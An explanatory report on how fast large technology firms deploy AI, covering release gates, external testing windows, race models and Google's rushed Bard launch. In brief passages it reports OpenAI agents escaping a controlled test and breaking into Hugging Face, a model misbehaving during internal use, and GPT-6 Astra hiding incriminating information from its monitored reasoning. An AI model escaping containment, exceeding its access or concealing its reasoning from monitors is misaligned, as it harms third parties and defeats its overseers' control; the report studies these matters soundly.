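# How fast large technology firms deploy AI, and whether their timelines can last

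## What deployment speed means and how it became a contest

Deployment is the point at which an AI system goes into use, whether by the public, a few selected customers or only the staff of the firm that built it. Since late 2022, the largest technology companies have timed deployment largely by what their rivals do. OpenAI, a San Francisco AI developer, released its chatbot ChatGPT free on the web in November 2022, and millions of people had tried it by the following February. O'Brien (2023), in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, described the effect on two much larger firms. Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI and adding its technology to Microsoft products. Google had comparable systems but had kept them in its laboratories, and it now came under pressure to respond.

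Deployment speed has two measures. One is the time a firm takes to bring a trained model to all its intended customers, a point the industry calls general availability. The other is release cadence, the number of days between releases. A firm working on several models at once can be slow by the first measure and fast by the second, because it can spend months checking each model and still release something every few weeks.

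The contest involves Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, which already had enormous customer bases when it began, and three younger firms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The younger firms build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest ability of their day. These firms are no longer small or separate from the giants. Microsoft has funded OpenAI, and xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Bensinger and Seetharaman (2026), in *Ten days that changed the course of AI*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning share sales that could value them well above $1 trillion.

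### From trained model to general availability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, describes the stages of AI development. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, alternating between further training and tests, and add the parts that make it a product, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. Developers have the most room to rush the steps that come after that.

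Firms evaluate a model before deploying it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes a "release gate" at which software runs the candidate model through benchmarks, hostile prompts and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The firm chooses which tests to run, what score counts as a pass and how to roll the product out. Dropping a test or relaxing a threshold saves days, and outsiders are unlikely to notice. People make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

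Outside evaluators may also examine the model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the firms that sign it to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or reasonable efforts to find evaluators fail, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The code treats 20 business days as an appropriate testing window for most purposes. In early 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had seven days to test an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model's help and only spot-checked, though it quotes the developers' documents. A short window rules out any test that takes long to build. Testing an earlier version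 lets the firm finish the model in the meantime, but the findings then describe a different version from the one customers receive.

Adding a filter is usually a quicker fix than retraining a model. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 without safeguards, the model produced some harmful pictures. The team added filters, then more detectors, and finally made the system stricter about images of children. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the last change also blocked some harmless requests. The same report counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about ten per working day. To handle that load, Microsoft has staff answer a few factual questions about each product, and the answers determine which requirements apply. This saves experts' time, but a wrong answer could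 lead to too light a review, so Microsoft has added quality checks.

Many firms use a model themselves before they sell it. This internal deployment can be temporary or permanent, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, so some models never reach the public. A firm that skips this stage loses the chance to observe ordinary, prolonged use while it can still withdraw the model without disrupting customers.

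Firms usually release a model in steps. Microsoft gave its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to selected customers in a private preview before opening a public preview in August 2026. Anthropic instead divided access to one model by audience. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and released the same model without those safeguards to a few trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5. Firms can shorten the steps from months to days, but harms that develop slowly then appear only after everyone has access.

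On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the work that followed, which included training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and attacking its safeguards to find gaps. Selected organisations got access on September 3, twenty-seven days after the company reached that conclusion. Paying users and developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

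Monitoring continues after launch and requires computing power more than time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's internal monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Paperwork can also continue after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public document on the model's tests and risks, appeared on release day, but the company had set up the health-benchmark test incorrectly. Early customers had the wrong scores until the company corrected them 19 days later.

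### The two meanings of "AI timeline"

An AI timeline can be a launch date or a forecast of when AI will reach some ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. In its early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI expected AGI's transformative impact to begin "within a few years". Bensinger and Seetharaman reported that researchers warned in September 2026 that AGI could be as little as three years away.

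A firm that believes the forecast has reason to bring its launches forward, because any delay uses up a larger share of the time it expects to have left to compete. A three-month delay takes up a fortieth of that time if managers expect ten more years of competition, but a twelfth if they expect three. The reward for winning also looks larger, since OpenAI predicts in its post that access to AGI "will determine economic success". The firm also needs customers and investors to pay for the next round of training, and Bensinger and Seetharaman attribute part of the current pace to the planned share sales. The forecast can have these effects even if it is wrong, as long as managers or investors act on it.

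The same belief can also be a reason to delay. If the next model may be dangerous, a near date leaves less time to prepare. Several chief executives called for slower development in September 2026 partly for that reason. Whether a firm responds to a forecast by launching sooner or later depends a good deal on what it expects its rivals to do.

### Genuine, effective and sustainable speed

Speed is genuine when the product a firm announced exists and works. The best indicator is the gap between the announcement and the day an ordinary customer can use the product as described. Staged releases make this gap harder to judge because headlines usually cover the preview. Safeguards can also make it hard to tell whether a product works as described. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts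 or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Fast deployment is effective if it brings use, value or a lasting lead. First-week sign-ups are weak evidence of this because curiosity and free trials inflate them. Continued use months later by customers who could stop paying is better evidence.

A pace of deployment is sustainable when the firm, its finances and the public institutions around it can support it. The clearest sign is whether testing time shrinks as releases come closer together. A firm that keeps its testing time intact has found a way to work faster, while one that cuts it gains part of its speed by checking less. Money can also run short. Hof (2026), in *AI safety worries multiply but everyone's still racing full speed ahead*, reported that the heads of the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom saw capital becoming a limit on AI's expansion.

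A launch can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A product may work from the first day but attract no users, or attract millions of users but lose money on each.

### What an incumbent has, and what it can lose

Existing customers and cash give established firms an advantage over start-ups. Microsoft can put an AI agent in the office software that companies already run, a browsing assistant in its Edge browser and an image model in Bing, so users have nothing new to find or install. This default placement is valuable because many people use whatever is in front of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which an established firm can pay from existing profits but a start-up must first raise from investors.

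Google can also lose its customers. It earns most of its money from advertising beside search results, and people search because they trust the answers. The analyst Dexter Thillien told O'Brien in early 2023 that wrong answers are "not great for a search engine". OpenAI had no search business to damage, and Microsoft had a small one. Microsoft also stood to gain in workplace software, where help with drafting a slide presentation is useful even if someone has to correct it. This difference in risk partly explains why Google, which had pioneered much of the technology, was not the first to release it.

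Caution was also a stated policy at Google. In November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at the company, said it would not be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce AI text and images without controls.

### From ChatGPT to December 2026

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2023:** Microsoft and OpenAI extend their partnership, while Google, after an internal "code red", tells one of its AI teams to prioritise a response.
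- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board fires its chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehires him within the week.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese firm DeepSeek releases R1, a rival reasoning model.
- **July 2025:** The EU publishes its Code of Practice, which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, requires a safety report before each release.
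- **February 2026:** OpenAI deploys the first model that it treats as having "High" cyber ability.
- **June 2026:** The US government takes Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricts OpenAI's, by the account of Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents escape a controlled test and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
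- **August 2026:** OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in part of its training.
- **September 3, 2026:** OpenAI begins a phased release of GPT-6 Astra, in what Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) presents as a bid to regain the initiative.
- **September 12, 2026:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development, and the heads of rival firms agree.
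- **October 2026:** Firms from Nvidia to Meta go on releasing models, Hof reports, while investors grow warier.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic goes public in what the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, ranks as the largest share offering on record.
- **December 2026:** Anthropic is holding back the pretraining of its next model until January, a delay that Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

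### Learning by release, or testing on the public

OpenAI argues for early release in its post on safety and alignment, which contrasts two views of progress. In the first, AGI arrives in a single jump, today's systems offer little practice for it, and developers should treat them with outsized caution. OpenAI says it followed this view when it initially withheld GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. In the second, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so each release prepares everyone for the next. Developers see how people really misuse the product, society has time to adjust, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

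Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, which looks a lot like slow iterative deployment.

Good evidence supports the central premise that laboratory tests miss problems. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites interviews with engineers who admitted they had no idea how a model would behave in production until it got there. They compensated with staged deployment and quick rollback. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model built to work unattended for long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that no existing test had caught. Staff withdrew access, turned the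 failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use.

But that was a small trial on the company's own staff, and OpenAI could stop it at will. The trial supports releasing in small, reversible steps, as Partnership on AI (2024), a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, also recommends. It is much weaker support for launching to everyone on a date chosen to match a rival's.

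Critics of early release argue that the firm collects the lessons and the revenue, while users, and people who never chose to use the product, live with the failures. Joe Benton, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic, told Bensinger and Seetharaman in September 2026 that at the present pace "you can't see the problems fast enough to fix them". This is central to the argument that firms learn from early release, because a lesson from one model helps only if it reaches the next one before launch and still applies there. Lessons sometimes apply less well to a new model. OpenAI, for example, monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that it is also unsettled whether safety cases,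 which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, suit a technology that changes this fast.

Defenders of early release can reply that an unreleased model can still do harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, not used by customers, and outsiders know least about the systems that firms use only internally. That seems right, and it means a later launch date does not by itself make a model safe. The remaining dispute is over how many people a firm must expose to a model to learn what its tests missed, and whether it leaves enough time before the next release to act on what it learns.

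## Models and experiments on why competing firms hurry

A firm that can release a product early has to weigh the extra income against the extra chance of an expensive failure. Releasing d days early pays the firm if

d × daily gain > added probability of failure × the firm's own loss from failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm can launch 30 days early, that each day brings in $5 million and that a serious failure would cost the firm $5 billion. The early launch earns $150 million, which is 3% of $5 billion, so on average the firm comes out ahead if the rush adds less than three percentage points to the chance of failure. If the same failure would also do $10 billion of harm to people outside the firm, the total loss is $15 billion, and the early launch is worth it overall only if the rush adds less than one point. Between one and three points, the firm profits on average, but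 the total expected harm exceeds the $150 million gain. At two points, the firm comes out $50 million ahead on average, while the expected harm to outsiders is $200 million.

Competition raises the daily gain. If a firm with no rival waits a month, it will mostly sell to the same customers a month later. If a rival is about to launch, some of those customers may sign up elsewhere and never come back. If competition doubles the daily gain, the firm in the example will accept an added risk of up to 6%.

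Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate pictures, the victim suffers harm that the developer does not. It is also unclear how far existing liability law would make developers pay, because harm is hard to trace to one design choice and several firms may share responsibility for a product.

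The added probability of failure is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A firm can work out a day's revenue from its sales, but it needs tests to judge the risk, and it often cuts testing to launch early.

### From patent races to AI races

Economists modeled races between firms long before they applied such models to AI. Glenn Loury in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, published models of patent races in which firms that invest more in research can expect to reach an invention sooner. In models from the 1980s, firms could see one another's progress, so a firm could overtake the leader or become discouraged and fall behind. Research in these models was costly but did not endanger anyone.

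*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of disaster. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets its capability by chance and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

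How much safety the teams give up depends on how many of them there are and how much they mind losing. Suppose two teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and each team's capability lies between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams the chance is 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

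In this example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team always wins, but it can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. When the teams are nearly level, the leader gives up almost all of its precautions to stay in front.

This model suits a race with a finish line and one winner. It fits product launches only loosely, because firms release a new AI model every few months and a firm that loses one round can win the next.

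In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, considered the pressures on firms to be more careful. Customers who can tell that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or buy something else. A public failure damages the firm's reputation and may bring lawsuits or burdensome regulation. All of these raise the firm's own loss in the break-even rule. If courts would make the firm in the example pay for the outsiders' $10 billion of harm, its break-even point would fall from 3% to 1%.

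Competition can favour safety. A customer who has had a bad experience can leave more easily if there is a good rival, which makes failure more expensive. Google, for example, had a lot to lose when it worried early on about wrong answers in search. But this only works if customers can judge safety, and Askell and colleagues argue that most buyers of advanced AI cannot. Liability is also limited, since a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. A start-up may therefore take a gamble that would be foolish for a large firm.

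Askell and colleagues also doubted that being first is always worth much. A firm that enters later can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. They described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. If that advantage is small, a firm gains little from each day it saves and has little reason to rush.

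They listed five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely: firms trust each other, all gain a lot from cooperating, each loses little if it cooperates and others do not, each gains little by cheating, and all lose heavily if they all cheat. Later models quantified some of these conditions.

### When two firms would slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g, which is slower than racing, so a firm that keeps racing will eventually pass it.

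There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, both face a hazard λ of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Even during a pause, models already above the threshold remain risky until safety catches up.

A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profit at a rate r.

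The simplest case has the two firms tied exactly at the threshold, with a hazard that is constant above it. If both pace themselves along the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. The value of all future profit, as a multiple of current profit, is then

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them at any time. The value is

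1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing if the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With g = 0.5, α − β = 0.04 and r = 0.06, this cutoff is 0.02 per period. At these values, pacing is worth 25 times current profit, while racing is worth 33 times at a hazard of 0.01, 25 times at 0.02 and 20 times at 0.03.

The formulas compare both firms pacing with both firms racing, but each firm decides for itself. Pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course on its own, only if each firm expects the other to respond. If a firm knows that its rival will see it speed up and will race from then on, speeding up gets it the racing payoff and no lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with responses like this, pacing is an equilibrium whenever the hazard is at or above the cutoff.

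Racing can also be an equilibrium at the same hazard. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down makes the firm safer only briefly and gives up its lead. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is above (1 − g)α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06 in the example, this second cutoff is 0.05. Below 0.02, the firms cannot sustain pacing from a tie at the threshold. From 0.02 to 0.05, they may pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 0.05, pacing is an equilibrium but universal racing is not.

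In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace but could still end up racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it tries pacing against a rival that never slows down, and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is less than 2%, but a profit-maximising firm would still choose to race.

Firms that are already far above the threshold keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to disaster in the meantime. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, firms are more patient, or the hazard is higher. Executives who think the risk is small will therefore race even if they are wrong. The firms in the model also consider only their own losses from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to pace.

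### How secrecy changes the race

Rivals may not know how good a firm's unreleased models are. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly starts racing can use the lag to build a lead. If the lag is six months and a firm that chooses safety advances half as fast as one that races, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work by the time the rival finds out.

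If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible with any lag. Between the two, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough, and the longest lag allowed depends heavily on the hazard. With the rates used above, the formula allows a lag of about nine periods when the hazard is 0.03, but less than one period when it is 0.021. An outside evaluator who works inside the firm and reports its progress could shorten the lag.

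This seems to contradict the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models differ in what firms can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to cut precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose repeatedly, so each can reward or punish what it sees its rivals do.

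In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a related race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. When firms can hardly see each other, each learns of the other's stop too late to respond, and racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. When they see each other clearly, every equilibrium ends with the firms stopping. Even then, each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has.

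The later models are the better guide because real AI firms deal with each other repeatedly and can change course. Transparency probably helps if it shows what a rival is doing in time for others to respond. An announcement that a rival is about to launch could still have the effect that Armstrong and colleagues feared if other firms cannot check the rival's safety work.

### Three firms, one prize and a shared risk

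*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimated how much faster three competing firms would develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm always spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and divides the rest between capability research and customers.

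In a model of three competing firms, a catastrophe at any one destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each firm keeps a basic value and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing early improves a firm's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A firm that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

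The three firms hurry because each counts only a third of the danger it creates, while the other two bear the rest. Each also wants to win the prize itself, even though which firm wins makes no difference to the industry as a whole.

Gan expresses the result as the safety benefit a firm demands before accepting another month of delay. The benefit is a fall in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the firms' joint value, a fall of 0.0025 is enough, which just covers the cost of waiting. A racing firm demands 0.083, of which 0.0025 comes from the cost of waiting, 0.005 from the danger that falls on the other firms, and 0.075 from the contest for the prize.

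In the model, racing firms put half of their computing power into capability research and complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. The rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, but progress continues because computing power doubles every six months, so even this tiny share eventually becomes a lot of research.

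Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 75% and the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based them on its own judgement. Gan also assumed that racing firms spend half of their computing on research, and then set the pull of the prize at the level that would produce that share. The 0.075 is therefore what remains after the other two parts, and nobody has measured it in a market. The model can show what would follow if the scenario were right, but it gives no evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

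Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule still slows development a great deal, but the prize explains less of the difference.

| | 75% assumed | 25% assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when three firms race | 75% | 25% |
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |
| Safety benefit a racing firm demands for a month's delay | 0.083 | 0.017 |
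| Share of the risk gap due to the prize, if Gan removes it first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the prize, if Gan removes it second | 39% | 20% |

The 48 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The last two rows differ so much because the two forces multiply each other. A firm that ignores two thirds of the danger responds more strongly to any prize. Averaged over both orders in which the forces can be added, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second.

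The calibration fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Below that level, impatience and the danger that falls on others are enough to push the firms past the assumed research share, even without a prize. This limit is serious because surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher, since it describes a world where a full-speed takeoff is already happening. The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. If Gan keeps the pull of the prize unchanged in that case, the firms race even harder.

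### Open publication, one firm's restraint and the White House accord

Gan's most surprising result is that firms would slow down to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No firm could then get ahead, so speed would no longer help a firm win the prize. Each firm's research would also move all of them forward together, so each would take account of the full danger.

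That requires complete and instant publication. Real firms publish late and keep some research to themselves, which restores part of the contest. The model also leaves out the help that publication gives foreign rivals. Gan's result suggests that openness changes incentives, but it is little help in predicting what happens when one firm releases one model.

A firm that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule binding all three firms. If one firm cuts its research to the level the rule would set, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about 27% of the improvement the rule would bring. But if the prize is small compared with the rest of a firm's value, a little restraint by one firm can lead the others to speed up.

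Gan applied the model to the voluntary accord on safety controls and audits that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each firm still gains as much by going faster, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. It could still reduce risk if the audits led firms to do more safety work. In the model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing lowers the chance of catastrophe among racing firms from 75% to about 54%. The firms offset part of this benefit by also spending more on capability research. With safety research at 25% and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

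The model's assumptions nearly guarantee its conclusion about speed. Firms choose one research share and keep to it, and an audit cannot find a problem that stops a project. In practice, a bad audit might well delay an AI model, and Gan acknowledges that the calculation does not measure how well the accord's oversight works. It is more useful as a warning that firms may respond to better safety by taking more risk elsewhere.

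### Faster development and earlier launches

The race models described so far concern the speed of development, and none includes the decision of when to launch a finished AI model. Revenue from customers does not affect firms' choices in Gan's model, but it is the only reason to launch early in the break-even rule. A firm can develop quickly and release cautiously, or rush out a product based on an old AI model. Evidence that rivalry speeds up research is therefore only indirect evidence that it shortens the final checks before launch.

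*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models when a laboratory releases an AI model that can find security flaws, which helps both attackers and the people who defend software. Attackers need only find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it. If both sides get the AI model on the same day, the defenders may end up worse off than before.

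The laboratory can instead give defenders the model first. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws before the model's public release. A longer head start protects more people but delays the income from a general launch, and the best release date balances the two. Some period of early access was better for both the defenders and the laboratory across the range of assumptions that Landolt and colleagues tested.

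However, the paper assumes that the laboratory has no competitor and cares about the defenders' welfare. A competitor with a similar model would give the laboratory more to lose from each day of delay and so shorten the head start. The estimates of what AI can do for each side also came from a panel of language models. The paper makes a good case for staged release, but it cannot show how long the stages would last if laboratories were competing.

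### A race between volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a test of how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment, and the main regressions cover 338. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player in front won 100 points, or the two shared the points if they were level.

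Choosing Unsafe raised a player's risk of losing everything earned in the race, but the risk applied only to a player who won or tied. It was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60% cap had a 40% chance of losing those earnings.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that players would choose Unsafe less often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. But players chose Unsafe almost equally often under the two caps, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict who would choose it.

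The researchers added the 10% cap later, after players did not behave as the original model predicted. The group with this cap differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The regression and the paper's discussion suggest more Unsafe play under the 10% cap, as one would expect, although a figure caption reports the opposite.

The findings about rivalry are exploratory, since the researchers looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had chosen it in the round before, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one regression. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it again later.

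Even the result on rivals' moves depends on the method. The researchers had also planned a regression that allows for some pairs playing more aggressively than others throughout. In that regression, when a player's own last move was Safe, the rival's move multiplies the odds by about 1.3 instead of about 1.9, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect what the two players in a pair had in common.

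The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an Unsafe choice, so players who were behind took more risks. That result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates are reversed, with a lead associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not show that one round's move caused the next.

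### From stylised firms and volunteers to executives

The models show that firms can race when all of them would prefer to slow down, even if none of them is reckless or misinformed. They also show what to look for in real firms, such as how much a lead is worth and how soon rivals find out about it. They do not measure how strong these pressures are at Microsoft or Google, because the modelers chose the numbers or took them from scenarios.

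The experiment tested real people, but in a situation far from an executive's. They were strangers playing for small sums in a game that lasted nine or ten rounds on average, with no board, customers or regulators to answer to. Their Unsafe choices put only their own winnings at risk, so the game left out the harm to outsiders that makes a firm's break-even point differ from everyone else's. An executive might be more careful than these players because a failure could end a career, or less careful because others would bear the harm.

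More fundamentally, the experiment had no comparison group developing the same technology alone, because every participant had a rival. It can suggest how players respond to a competitor's moves, but it cannot show that competition made them act less safely. Having some participants work alone, or making failures cost a third person money, would test the theory more directly.

Replacing the volunteers with AI would not solve this. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race and found that the models could often recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game. Giving a model correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for its answers, could change how it played. Different models also played very differently, so a result from one may not apply to another AI system, let alone a company.

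Managers' records are better evidence on this point, because they can show whether someone moved a launch date after hearing about a rival's plans.

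## Internal documents and insider accounts of how launch dates are set

In 2020 Google announced a chatbot called Meena but judged it too risky to release. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out, Google released a similar chatbot, Bard, against the advice of two of its reviewers. This account comes from *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article that drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies. Competition may not explain the whole change, because chatbots had improved since 2020, but Google's executives began to loosen the company's review process within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

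### Google's fast track for Bard

In December 2022 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", an internal emergency that upended existing plans. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* reported that the company moved teams onto AI products for the months before a conference expected in May. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of senior executives that Pichai was pushing hard for releases and that they should fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who ran the group that checked products against Google's AI principles, attended the meeting and, in a recording, recalled Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

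By January 2023, The New York Times had seen a slide presentation of Google's plan to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Google used a "Green Lane" initiative to push the staff who check fairness and ethics to approve AI products faster, and it wanted product teams to do some of their own reviews. It would also "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted at release. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the search demonstration, but Google set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. A spokesperson replied that Google continued to test its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

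Google scored products for readiness in several categories. Child safety still required 100%, but Gennai told her team at a December meeting that a lower fairness score of 80% or 85% might be enough for a launch, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

Staff who tried Bard before its release found serious faults. One reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in a message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong. *Chatbots Got Big—and Their Ethical Red Flags Got Bigger* noted that the chatbot had also made a factual error in its first public demonstration.

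In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk assessment that recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. She told Bloomberg she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

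In both versions, the reviewers did not make the final decision. Gennai said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed. Employees also said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive faults in a product labeled an experiment. If both accounts are right, calling Bard an experiment lowered public expectations and also removed a possible veto by the reviewers.

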